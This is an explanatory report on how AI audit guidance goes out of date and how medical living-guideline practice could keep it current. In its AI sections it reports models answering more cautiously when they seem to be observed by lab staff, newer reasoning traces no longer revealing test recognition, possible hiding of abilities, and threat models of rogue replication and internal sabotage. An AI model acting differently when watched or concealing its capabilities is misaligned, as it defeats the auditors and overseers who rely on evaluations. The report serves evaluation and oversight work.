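# Keeping AI audit guidance current: living guidelines, rapid revision and versioned tests

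## What AI auditors need to know and why it goes out of date

An AI audit is an independent examination of an AI system, or of its developer's practices, against stated criteria. An auditor might check whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, whether it does things its user never asked for, or whether the company that built it follows its own safety policy. The field is young and small. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Andrew Freedman, head of the non-profit Fathom, counts a few dozen organisations worldwide, but demand is growing. In September 2026 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary commitment to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and three US states have taken first steps towards third-party audits, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation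 for third-party audits*.

Auditors need shared written guidance on what to examine, how to test it and which results count as findings. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves, and that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

### One audit, taken apart

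*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest definition so far of an audit for the most capable systems. It defines a frontier AI audit as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", combined with an evaluation of the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. Both parts depend on deep, secure access to non-public information. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems whose performance is at most a year behind the best.

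A worked example is *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR calls it an external review, not an audit, and the review covers only one section of one company report, but it has all the parts an audit needs.

Anthropic claimed that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. It argued that the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and it treated AI research as an early proxy for the other sciences.

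METR assessed each major claim by asking whether Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it. It rated an objection "critical" if it was likely to affect the report's key conclusion, and "significant" if it added meaningful uncertainty without changing that conclusion.

The main evidence was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, which METR found weak. On the most important question, the lowest available answer was a chance below 50% within three months, so an employee who estimated a 1% chance and one who estimated a 49% chance had to give the same answer. Five respondents first gave some other answer, and when Anthropic followed up with them, one never directly answered the question. In its original review, summarised in May (METR, 2026), METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a "no". METR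 also drew on non-public documents, its own measurements of the model, and several months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of it automating a risky science.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to show it. Its conclusion did not extend to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model.

How reliable such a conclusion is depends on how deeply the auditor could investigate. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit. They give their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty".

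| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can see | What can still escape the auditor | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Inputs and outputs of several model versions; some non-public documents | Any intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of training and testing logs; staff across several departments | Problems outside the sampled areas; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
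| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Wholly new evasion techniques | Several million dollars a year |

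In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They recommended it as the minimum for all frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and described AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible. METR's review probably sits near the bottom of the scale, since METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with the five employees. Brundage and colleagues warn that conclusions at AAL-1 go out of date quickly.

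### Four kinds of written knowledge

An auditor doing a job like METR's uses process rules, threat catalogues, test methods and suites, and thresholds for what counts as a finding. These go out of date at very different speeds.

Process rules cover an audit's independence, access, time, payment and publication. The main example in AI is AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. Its founding members include METR, RAND and SecureBio, and the European AI Office has endorsed its key provisions, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). Under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR reported that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five days to evaluate the Astra model but received four. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. The rule did not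 get SecureBio more time, but readers of the disclosure could compare the four days with the 20 in AEF-1.

A threat catalogue lists ways an AI system can cause harm or be attacked. Catalogues range from long lists such as ATLAS, the non-profit MITRE's public list of attack techniques against AI systems, to the two threats METR considered when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The first was AI research automation, which METR defined as AI speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold or otherwise setting off a rapid intelligence explosion. The second was "rogue replication", in which a system acquires and keeps the resources to run independently of humans. METR left out sabotage by a model inside the company that built it. It had assessed that risk for GPT-5 in August, but found it increasingly hard to decide which kinds of sabotage to include. METR's *Frontier Risk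 Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot, under way by February 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. It covered a related risk, rogue deployments of AI agents inside AI companies.

Test methods and suites are the procedures and task sets that produce the measurements. To measure an AI agent's time horizon, for example, METR collects tasks, mostly in software (170 in the November 2025 evaluation), and estimates how long each takes a skilled person, usually by paying people to do it. AI agents then attempt every task, and METR fits a curve relating each agent's success rate to task length. The time horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, according to the curve. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Governments also write guidance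 on test methods. In July 2026, NAAIMES (2026), a network of nine countries and the European Union, issued a best-practice document for third-party evaluators.

A measurement becomes a finding only when someone has set a threshold. In the same evaluation, METR used a time horizon of 20 hours, judging that a model below that would still be unable to cause a catastrophe by either of the two routes in its catalogue. The "critical" grade in METR's later review of Anthropic is also a threshold, but one expressed in words.

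### How tests and thresholds lose their validity

In November 2025, METR limited its conclusion about the risk from further development to the next six months. Time horizons had been doubling every four to seven months, and METR projected that growth forward to a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Because this was under 20 hours, METR called the risk very low for that period, provided that no breakthrough broke the trend. The six months ended in spring 2026, so auditors can no longer cite the finding as current.

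METR also estimated the longest time horizon its task suite could measure, using a hypothetical agent that matched the best result any real agent had achieved on each task. This agent's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes after METR removed tasks that looked faulty, and METR warned that the method overestimates. The 20-hour threshold was therefore already beyond the range in which METR had shown its suite to work.

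Anthropic ran into the same difficulty within three months. Its February 2026 report relied on a staff survey because, as METR notes, Opus 4.6 and its predecessors had saturated most of the company's autonomy tests, scoring so close to the maximum that the tests could no longer rule much out. The threshold, whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, also became harder to apply. It works well while the answer is plainly no, but once five of 16 colleagues hesitate, the result starts to depend on how the question is worded. Anthropic wrote that it expected such assessments to become much more ambiguous.

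A method can also fail because the models change their behaviour. In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that the models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length when the user appeared to be an employee of an AI laboratory. Older models' reasoning traces (the text a model writes before it answers) sometimes showed that the model had recognised the person. According to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, those of newer models no longer do. Auditors use these traces as evidence. METR, for example, had searched those of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for signs that the model was hiding its abilities, found none, and called its own evidence weak. Finding no such signs in a newer model's trace is weaker evidence than it would have been a year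 earlier.

Process rules last longer because they govern people and organisations. They address questions that are the same for every model, such as whether an auditor may hold shares in the company or whether the company may block publication. Anthropic held a general right to veto METR's review, and METR wants to end that arrangement. Other professions settled many of these questions long ago. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, by the audit firm BABL AI, points to ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work outside financial statements, and argues that AI auditing needs AI-specific content, not a new theory of independence. Standards bodies have tended to write the more durable rules first. ISO/IEC 42006, the subject of City AM's *British body tames AI audit frontier with world's first global standard*, sets requirements for the organisations that certify AI management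 systems. NIST, the US standards institute, has kept specific test methods out of its proposed draft standard on AI testing because those methods are changing so much. Numbers in a process rule can still go out of date. For example, 20 business days may prove too few for systems of many cooperating agents.

### The dilemma, and three ways of handling it

Audit guidance becomes wrong if it is never updated. Auditors following a manual frozen in November 2025 would run saturated tests and trust reasoning traces more than they should. But constant revision also causes problems. Nobody can train auditors in a procedure that will change next month, and a developer can fairly object to a criterion that appeared after its audit began. Results also stop being comparable. When METR removed seven problematic tasks from its suite, the measured time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rose from 2 hours 42 minutes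 to 3 hours 28 minutes. Two auditors using slightly different task lists could report that gap as progress even though the model was the same.

Some rule-makers avoid the dilemma by leaving out details that would go out of date. The EU's AI Act makes evaluation a legal duty without defining it technically, as *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) notes. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes detailed audit guidelines for AI model providers, yet tells auditors to adapt their procedures to best practice at the time of the audit. Such texts stay valid for years, but two auditors can both comply with them while examining quite different things. This leaves much of the decision about what to examine to whoever has more bargaining power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies currently have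 more of that power.

The alternative is to write down the content that will go out of date and plan to revise it. People easily confuse the three terms for ways of doing this. Suppose an auditors' manual contains forty recommendations, one of which tells auditors to read a model's reasoning trace for signs that it has recognised a test, and then the Transluce result appears.

If the manual is living guidance, its steward (the body responsible for maintaining it) is already searching for evidence of this kind, and revises the one recommendation as soon as the evidence is strong enough, leaving the other thirty-nine unchanged. Interim guidance suits a steward that cannot move so fast, perhaps because every change to the manual needs a public consultation and a vote. The steward issues a short notice now, advising auditors not to rely on the trace alone until the formal revision replaces the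 notice. If the manual is versioned, each edition has a number, a date and a record of changes. An audit report from July can then cite edition 1.0 and a report from October can cite edition 1.1, so a reader can see that the two auditors followed different instructions.

"Living" therefore describes when a text changes and how much of it changes at a time, "interim" describes its status until a fuller text arrives, and "versioned" describes whether readers can tell which text was in force. A document can be more than one of these. AEF-1 is versioned, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites it as Version 1, updated December 4, 2025. It is also interim to some extent, since Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed gold one to follow. Living guidance differs from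 the "living assessments" that Brundage and colleagues call for, which are audit findings that lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

Medicine, cybersecurity and financial auditing all revise guidance while people are using it, and their methods cover most of the work in AI auditing. A steward first has to choose which guidance to review continuously, since it cannot watch everything. It then gathers new evidence and revises individual recommendations. Catalogues of attack techniques, vulnerability lists and security testing manuals also need upkeep. When a formal standard lags behind, someone must issue interim guidance. Those who maintain evaluation suites must add new tasks while keeping new scores comparable with older ones, and cleanly withdraw tests that have stopped working. Each audit needs a rule for which version applies to it. The remaining questions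 are whether this kind of revision can keep pace with AI systems and who should maintain and pay for the guidance, including whether a professional body should write the auditors' body of knowledge.

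## Deciding which guidance to review continuously

### One recommendation at a time

Medical organisations usually update a clinical guideline by reopening the whole document at a fixed interval, such as every three years. Akl, Meerpohl and colleagues (2017), in *Living systematic reviews*, describe two problems with this. Some recommendations go out of date early and stay wrong until the next revision, while the panel spends time re-examining others whose evidence has not changed. A shorter interval reduces the first problem but worsens the second. They cite a Spanish study in which a fifth of recommendations were out of date three years after publication, so most were still current.

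*A Framework for the Development of Living Practice Guidelines in Health Care* (El Mikati, 2022) presents a general framework, refined with 51 people who had experience of guidelines. One of its main principles is to update recommendations individually, with each going through phases of initiation, maintenance and retirement. The framework leaves the practical details to each organisation.

The 2017 definition called for an update as soon as relevant new evidence appeared. Schünemann (2023), one of the framework's developers, calls this too simple in the talk *Living guidelines*, because much new evidence is weak or would not change any decision. Under the revised definition, the steward need only take "potentially consequential evidence" into account soon after it appears, which means monitoring evidence continuously but rewriting the guidance only occasionally.

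Each recommendation needs its own question and evidence summary, because the text around it may change at a different time. It also needs a permanent identifier so that readers can follow it from one edition to the next. The Australian Living Evidence Consortium's *The Living Guidelines Handbook* (2022) suggests numbering editions of the whole guideline like software. Version 1.3 becomes 2.0 when a recommendation is added or changes in strength or direction, and 1.4 after a new search or a small edit. A change log lists the differences between versions.

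The dating of recommendations changes most. A reader cannot tell from a single publication date whether an old recommendation is still right or has been forgotten. Schünemann's sample recommendation therefore includes the date to which the evidence search is current, whether the last review changed the text, and whether this is the latest version. *Updating* (2024), a guide from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), also recommends giving the date of the next review, including for traditional guidelines. An entry in an audit manual might read: "Recommendation 14, version 2. Text changed 3 March 2026. Evidence checked to 30 September 2026, no change. Next check due 31 December 2026."

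Some recommendations depend on others. Akl and colleagues give the example of a treatment that doctors should offer only after a certain test. If new evidence changes the advice on the test, the advice on the treatment may have to change too, so both need continuous review.

### Three conditions for continuous review

Continuous review takes regular searches and a panel of experts who can meet at short notice, so a steward has to choose which guidance to review this way. Akl and colleagues set three conditions for that choice, and the Australian handbook requires all three.

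**The recommendation matters to decisions.** The handbook's examples include new diseases, new classes of drug, and questions on which doctors' practice varies widely. According to *The National COVID‐19 Clinical Evidence Taskforce*, expert panels in Australia divided this condition into the likely effect on patients, the share of patients affected and how much practice varied, and considered these alongside the other two conditions. New studies may well change a recommendation that fails this condition, but few people would act differently, so it can wait for a scheduled review.

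**The existing evidence is uncertain.** A typical candidate is a recommendation that the panel made only conditionally because the studies behind it were weak. Statins for preventing heart disease, folic acid in pregnancy and the polio vaccine don't meet this criterion. They are very important, but only a very large, high-quality trial could overturn the advice, so a team that searched every month would mostly find studies that confirm it.

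**New evidence is likely soon.** Trial registries and contact with researchers show which studies are coming. For rare diseases, or treatments that are hard to test ethically, there may be none. A recommendation can then be important and uncertain, but monthly searches will not help. The steward can still state the uncertainty and set a date to look again.

If only one or two conditions hold, the handbook suggests considering another approach. NHMRC's guide suggests reviewing stable recommendations every five to ten years, moderately active ones every three to five years, and fast-moving ones as evidence appears, or at least yearly. Search intervals also vary within continuous review. *What could health technology assessment learn from living clinical practice guidelines?* contrasts daily searches for COVID-19 guidelines at the height of the pandemic with searches every three months for stroke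 guidelines. The Australian handbook's working standard is to search every three months, and to consider and publish updated recommendations every six months.

Even a recommendation that meets all three conditions may not be reviewed continuously, because money and staff are limited. *Prioritising Recommendations for Conversion to Living Mode in the Australasian Bronchiolitis Guideline* (Loveys, Babl and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team chose from 41 recommendations on bronchiolitis, a common chest infection in infants. The team decided in advance that it could keep only four to six under continuous review. It set aside three on immunisation, which is decided by governments, and asked the 29 experts who had worked on the guideline to rank the other 38 as high, medium or low priority. The team included a recommendation if at least 75% of voters ranked it high or medium, and excluded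 it if at least 75% ranked it low.

Experts voted in two rounds, 25 in the first and 20 in the second. They selected four recommendations for continuous review, excluded 27 and reached no consensus on seven. Some of the excluded advice was among the most basic. For example, 23 of 25 experts voted to exclude the advice on how to recognise bronchiolitis, although no doctor could use the guideline without it. The team stopped as soon as it had four recommendations, so some of the seven undecided ones may also have deserved continuous review.

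### How long recommendations last

The best available figures on how long recommendations last come from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which ran all its COVID-19 guidelines as living guidelines. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,182 recommendations in 26 guidelines from March 2020 to the end of August 2022. NICE staff searched for new evidence every week and checked ongoing trials every month. The researchers, who worked at NICE, measured the time from a recommendation's publication until NICE updated or withdrew it, and counted an updated recommendation as a new one. They used a standard statistical method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which treats the 228 recommendations still unchanged at the cut-off date as having lasted at least that long.

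| Type of recommendation | Number | Median lifespan (days) | Middle half of lifespans (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,182 | 739 | 332–781 |
| Organising services | 620 | 739 | 643–781 |
| Patient experience | 110 | 733 | 345–795 |
| Diagnosis | 146 | 368 | 328–795 |
| Treatment with drugs | 205 | 335 | 161–775 |
| Treatment without drugs | 80 | 775 | 354–775 |

The remaining 21 recommendations, on prognosis or on drugs combined with other treatment, are too few to support strong conclusions. NICE took an average of 29 days to publish a change once it had a reason to act.

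Half of all recommendations lasted two years or more, even during a pandemic and with weekly searches. McFarlane and colleagues note that this may be longer than people expected, though it is much shorter than the 60 months that an earlier study found for whole NICE guidelines. But averages are a poor guide to how often to check, because a quarter of the drug recommendations lasted 161 days or less. A steward who checked the drug recommendations once a year would have been late for more than half of them.

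Treatment recommendations based on quantitative studies also had shorter lifespans. The median was 205 days for these 58 recommendations, against 354 days for the 218 based on the committee's consensus. This fits the third condition, since trials keep producing results that can overturn a recommendation, while a consensus may stand until someone reopens the discussion.

The study is a seriously limited guide to anything outside COVID-19. About 91% of the sample rested on consensus, so the overall median is weak evidence about guidance that rests on measurements. The study period was 913 days, so no longer life could be recorded for any recommendation. A recommendation's life could end because NICE found new evidence, but also because NICE merged it into another guideline, withdrew it or corrected a link. The median life was only 100 days for the 163 minor updates, which were mostly editorial.

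The 775-day median for treatment without drugs is also the upper quartile, so many of these recommendations must have ended at the same age. NICE probably changed or withdrew them in a batch. If so, part of the gap between 335 and 775 days reflects NICE's own schedule and not the pace of research. In the 2023 preprint of the study, McFarlane and colleagues add that people could disagree about which updates were major, and that the study did not measure whether the updates improved care.

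The study doesn't show how long a test method for AI will last, so its ranking is more useful for AI audits than its numbers. Drug recommendations, which depend on a stream of new measurements, went out of date sooner than recommendations on organising services. Test methods and thresholds for AI resemble the drug recommendations, and process rules resemble the recommendations on organising services.

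### Leaving continuous review, and retirement

A recommendation can remain in force after its continuous review ends. Akl and colleagues would allow a return to the ordinary schedule as soon as any one of the three conditions no longer holds. The Australian handbook also lets a steward drop items from continuous review when funding falls. Readers need to know when continuous review ends, because they may otherwise assume that it is still going on. The handbook asks developers to say that the guideline or question is no longer living, when it was living, and how they will update it. The American College of Physicians publishes an alert in its journal with a short reason.

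Retirement goes further, because the organisation stops endorsing the text. Larkin, O’Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Retiring a clinical guideline*, compared 16 handbooks from guideline organisations for Ireland's National Clinical Effectiveness Committee. Fifteen covered how to decide on retirement, but only seven covered how to announce, label or archive the result. Most required a decision five to ten years after publication, usually by an oversight committee. The common grounds were that:

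- the guideline had expired without an update
- a newer or fuller guideline had replaced it
- it no longer fitted clinical practice
- the organisation no longer considered it a priority.

Five years is far too long to wait before reviewing a test of AI systems. The Endocrine Society, an association of hormone specialists, has a practice that would suit audit guidance better. Since 2020 its committee has reviewed every active guideline each year and decided whether to affirm or retire it. The committee does not retire a guideline because of its age alone. In 2021 the society retired four guidelines without waiting for replacements.

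Scotland's guideline network may withdraw a guideline once the health service fully complies with it and it has become accepted practice. This is one of the less common grounds for withdrawal, and it would be a mistake in auditing. An auditor still needs a criterion that every developer meets, since the purpose of the audit is to detect when one of them stops meeting it.

Organisations also differ on what happens to the old text. Germany's association of medical societies removes an expired guideline from its website completely and supplies copies only to the societies that led the work. The Scottish network removes the text but keeps the title on its list, marked as withdrawn, with the reason. NHMRC keeps the document in an online archive, behind a notice that it is for historical and research purposes only. The US Preventive Services Task Force normally lists a topic as "active" for at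 least five years after the original recommendation, even if it has already decided to inactivate the topic, so readers cannot rely on the label.

Larkin and colleagues favour keeping a retired guideline on the public list with a clear statement that it is retired and why. They reviewed what handbooks prescribe and did not test whether readers notice such statements. The text of retired audit guidance should also stay available, because old audit reports will cite it and nobody can check those reports without it.

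### Sorting eight audit items

Suppose the steward of an AI audit manual has to sort eight items. The answers below are judgements, and the intervals are illustrative, not taken from any published standard.

| Item | Matters to findings? | Evidence uncertain? | New evidence soon? | Illustrative interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor independence, such as a ban on holding the developer's shares | Yes | No | No | 5 years |
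| Definitions of a "critical" and a "significant" objection | Yes | A little | No | 3 years |
| Log retention: how long a developer keeps records of its models' activity | Yes | Partly | No | 2 years, or when the law changes |
| Minimum working time for an evaluation | Yes | Yes | Slowly | 1 year |
| Cyber-capability threshold: the hacking ability that counts as a finding | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 months, and at each major model release |
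| Checking reasoning traces for signs that a model has recognised a test | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 months, and at each major model release |
| Jailbreak test set: prompts that try to make a model break its safety rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 month |
| Autonomy test on which leading models score near the maximum | No longer | No | No | None; consider withdrawal |

Three items qualify for continuous review. The jailbreak set has the shortest review interval because attackers keep inventing new prompts, and developers can train their models to resist the ones already published. The interval for the cyber threshold depends on how quickly models improve. If hacking ability grows as fast as the time horizons METR has measured, it could double two or three times between yearly checks.

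Minimum working time is the hardest guidance to classify. It clearly matters, and nobody has shown that the 20 business days in AEF-1 are the right minimum. But new evidence appears only when an evaluator discloses how much time it had and what it left out, as SecureBio did for Astra. A yearly review seems enough until such disclosures become routine.

The third condition also has to be read more broadly than in medicine. Doctors can look up most trials in a registry before the results appear. In AI, companies hold much of the evidence privately. METR, for example, had to use non-public documents to review Anthropic's claims. A steward who watched only for published papers might conclude that no new evidence was coming and put an item on a slow schedule just before a new model made it obsolete. This is why two of the intervals in the table include model releases.

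The cyber threshold and the reasoning-trace check are linked in the way Akl and colleagues describe. A score below the threshold is reassuring only if the model was not hiding its ability, and auditors partly rely on the traces to judge that. If the steward weakens the advice on traces, it has to reopen the advice on the threshold the same day, even if no review is due. Auditors who trust the traces less may also depend more on logs of what the model did, and two years would then be too long to wait before asking whether developers keep those logs long enough.

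## Collecting new evidence and revising a recommendation

Each recommendation under continuous review goes through the same cycle. The steward searches for new studies, adds the relevant ones to a summary of the evidence and rates how certain that summary is. It then compares the result with a trigger, a condition set in advance for starting a revision. If the evidence meets it, a panel of experts decides whether to change the recommendation, and the steward publishes the decision with a record of what changed.

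The World Health Organization (WHO) has revised its guideline on drugs for COVID-19 many times as new evidence came in. *Therapeutics and COVID-19* (2025) lists 14 earlier versions, dated from 2 September 2020 to 10 November 2023. In that time WHO advised against the antiviral drug remdesivir and later recommended it for some of the same patients.

### Who does what

How often a team searches depends on how fast studies appear. Australia's National COVID-19 Clinical Evidence Taskforce at first searched every day for all its questions. According to the Australian Living Evidence Consortium, it later kept daily searches only for high-priority questions and searched weekly for the rest. One search strategy is rarely enough. *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* (Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues, 2026) describes three groups that pooled their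 searches for trials of long COVID treatments. Only about a quarter of the trials turned up in all three groups' searches.

Reviewers then read titles and abstracts, and read the full text of anything that looks relevant. They extract each study's results and judge whether flaws in the study could have biased those results. WHO combines the results using living network meta-analyses, which pool trials of many drugs and can compare two drugs that no trial has tested against each other.

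WHO's *Therapeutics and COVID-19* (2022), the 12th version, explains who makes the decisions. A steering committee of WHO staff meets regularly to decide when to start an update, using evidence from WHO's rapid review team and other sources. The committee also chooses the members of the Guideline Development Group, which agrees on the recommendations and includes former COVID-19 patients. Outside reviewers check the draft for factual errors and unclear wording, and WHO may ask a drug company's technical staff to comment on a new drug. Two WHO committees then approve the text.

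The published version has a section on what triggered the update, and its contents page dates each recommendation separately. The 12th version, for example, lists advice on remdesivir from 16 September 2022 alongside advice on corticosteroids from 2 September 2020.

### Rating the evidence with GRADE

WHO and the Australian groups rate evidence with a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). It has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating for any of five reasons:

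- risk of bias, when flaws in a study's design or conduct could have distorted its results
- inconsistency, when studies disagree without a clear explanation
- indirectness, when the studies covered different patients, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question
- imprecision, when there were too few patients or events to give a firm estimate
- publication bias, when unfavourable studies have probably gone unpublished.

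Panels rate the evidence on a drug separately for each outcome. For remdesivir in patients with non-severe COVID-19, WHO's panel rated the evidence on hospital admission as moderate, because the one trial that measured it recorded only 23 admissions. It rated the evidence on mechanical ventilation as very low. The estimate for that outcome came from 261 patients and was compatible with both an important benefit and an important harm.

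The strength of a recommendation is a separate judgement. In *A living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19* (2020), the version published in the medical journal *The BMJ*, a strong recommendation means that all or nearly all informed people would want the treatment, and a weak or conditional one means that most would. Panels also consider cost, fairness, feasibility and what patients value, so a recommendation can change without a new trial. The Australian handbook gives the example of a drug that becomes cheaper when its patent ends.

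### Setting a trigger

The Australian handbook's default is to act on every new study as soon as it appears, even though this wastes some work. Alternatively, a panel can agree beforehand on what will trigger action. If it chose the trigger after seeing the results, its members could include only the studies they liked.

The table shows the handbook's four main types of trigger. The last column gives illustrative versions for an AI audit method that researchers have tested with planted faults, which are flaws they build into a model to see whether auditors find them.

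| Type | Medical trigger | Possible audit trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of evidence | New studies reach an agreed size, such as 100 participants | New results cover at least five recent models |
| Precision | The confidence interval moves in relation to a decision threshold | The whole interval for the detection rate falls below 80% |
| Certainty | The GRADE rating changes, for example from low to moderate | A planted-fault experiment replaces expert opinion as the main evidence |
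| Size of effect | The difference reaches an agreed size, such as 20 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients | The method misses 10 more planted faults per 100 than before |

Besides new studies, NICE, the UK institute, acts on changes in law or policy, a drug's withdrawal from the market, significant safety warnings, and real-world data showing a rise in hospital admissions for a disease, as McFarlane and colleagues report. An audit steward would need similar triggers for new laws and serious incidents.

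Meeting a trigger need not lead directly to a rewrite. In the process that Schünemann describes, the panel's chairs first decide whether to go ahead with reconsidering a recommendation. If they do, they ask the panel whether the new evidence does at least one of the following:

- gives the first data on a critical outcome
- importantly changes the size of the effect on a critical outcome
- raises the certainty for such an outcome, ideally from low or very low to moderate or high
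- could change another judgement that mattered to the recommendation, such as cost or feasibility.

The panel reopens the recommendation if more than half its members agree. It also sets thresholds in advance for small, moderate and large effects, which keeps its judgements consistent across recommendations.

A trigger that is too sensitive wastes the panel's time, and one that is not sensitive enough leaves bad advice in force. The compromise is to search often and rewrite only occasionally. Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review*, report 30 search updates but only three full updates of their review. Studies that don't meet the trigger still accumulate, so the handbook's guidance is to list them publicly and set a date for dealing with them.

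Frequent checking also creates a statistical problem. A team that recalculates the result after every study, and acts the first time it is statistically significant, will sometimes act on a chance finding. According to the handbook, Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews, did not recommend correcting for this. Natarajan and colleagues report the view that correction is unnecessary when a review only summarises the best current evidence but may matter when a result automatically leads to a decision. On that view, a steward with a formal trigger has more reason to correct than one without.

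### How WHO changed its advice on remdesivir

| Date | WHO's advice on remdesivir | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2020 | Conditional recommendation against, whatever the severity | Four trials with 7,333 hospital patients |
| 22 April 2022 | Conditional recommendation for non-severe patients at highest risk of hospital admission | Five trials with 2,709 patients, one of which measured admissions |
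| 16 September 2022 | Conditional recommendation for severe patients, and against for critical ones | Five trials with 7,643 severe or critical patients |

WHO made the first decision quickly. Its own large trial, SOLIDARITY, released its results as a preprint, before peer review, on 15 October 2020. *Update to living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19* (2020) announced the recommendation 36 days later. WHO's *Therapeutics and COVID-19* (2021) dates the peer-reviewed paper to 1 December, 11 days after the recommendation. The next change came 17 months later, and another followed five months after that. Those gaps include the time researchers needed to run the trials, so they don't measure how fast WHO worked.

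The April 2022 decision shows how a decision threshold works. The panel judged that most patients would consider the benefit important if treating 1,000 people prevented at least 60 hospital admissions. In the one trial that measured admissions, with 562 participants, remdesivir cut the odds of admission by 75%. The benefit to a patient depended on their risk without treatment. Per 1,000 people treated, the drug would prevent 26 admissions at a 3.5% risk, 44 at 6% and 73 at 10%. Only the last group passed the threshold, so the panel recommended the drug only for patients with a risk above 10%. Even for that group, the 95% interval ran from 11 to 93 admissions prevented, so the true benefit could be well below 60.

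The September 2022 decision was harder to justify. In severe and critical patients combined, remdesivir probably had little or no effect on deaths, with 124 per 1,000 on the drug and 130 per 1,000 without it. The panel changed its advice mainly because it considered the two groups separately. The odds ratio for death was 0.89 in severe patients and 1.15 in critical patients, where a ratio below 1 means fewer deaths with the drug. Both confidence intervals included 1, the value for no effect.

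If researchers split patients into enough groups, one may show a benefit by chance, so the panel used a checklist to judge whether the difference between its groups was believable. Chance remained a possible explanation, since the statistical test gave the equivalent of p = 0.06. But the comparison was made within trials, the pattern was mostly similar across them, and an antiviral could plausibly help more before the disease becomes critical. The panel rated the difference as moderately credible and the evidence on deaths in severe patients as low certainty, and it made both recommendations conditional. Another panel could reasonably have left the 2020 advice in place for severe patients.

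In the same version, WHO changed its advice on two antibody treatments, sotrovimab and casirivimab-imdevimab, from conditionally in favour to strongly against, because laboratory tests showed that they neutralised the virus variants then circulating much less well. The panel agreed that a drug that fails in the laboratory will very probably fail in patients, so it accepted laboratory evidence as enough to withdraw a recommendation. To recommend a new antibody that worked in the laboratory, it would still need a clinical trial.

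Thresholds can also change. By November 2023 the *BMJ* version recommended remdesivir, still conditionally, for non-severe patients with about a 6% risk of admission. This group would not have qualified on the 2022 figures, because treatment would have prevented 44 admissions per 1,000 and the threshold was 60. The panel must have changed its threshold, its estimate of the benefit, or the way it used them. A good change record shows which of these changed, so that readers can distinguish new evidence from a new standard.

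### What revision costs, and how it fails

The 29-day average for NICE, mentioned earlier, understates the time between new evidence and new advice. McFarlane and colleagues measured from NICE's decision to update, which leaves out the time spent finding and assessing the evidence. They also counted withdrawals and small edits as updates; changes to recommendations based on quantitative evidence took 38 days on average. NICE had advantages a new steward would lack, including a panel it could call on when needed and reusable data from other organisations.

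The Australian taskforce combined its daily searches with weekly panel meetings at the height of the pandemic, and by 2022 its guideline had reached version 57. It saved some work by exchanging extracted data and evidence summaries with NICE. It also dropped procedures that were not useful. For example, it stopped emailing authors about preprints that were still unpublished after two months, because the authors did not reply and only very small studies remained unpublished.

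Workload is difficult to predict. Natarajan and colleagues cite an evaluation of pilot living reviews in which authors spent between five minutes and 32 hours a month on the work, and teams screened between three and 300 records. A Pan American Health Organization review of COVID-19 treatments grew from 44 studies in April 2020 to 924 randomised trials after 48 updates.

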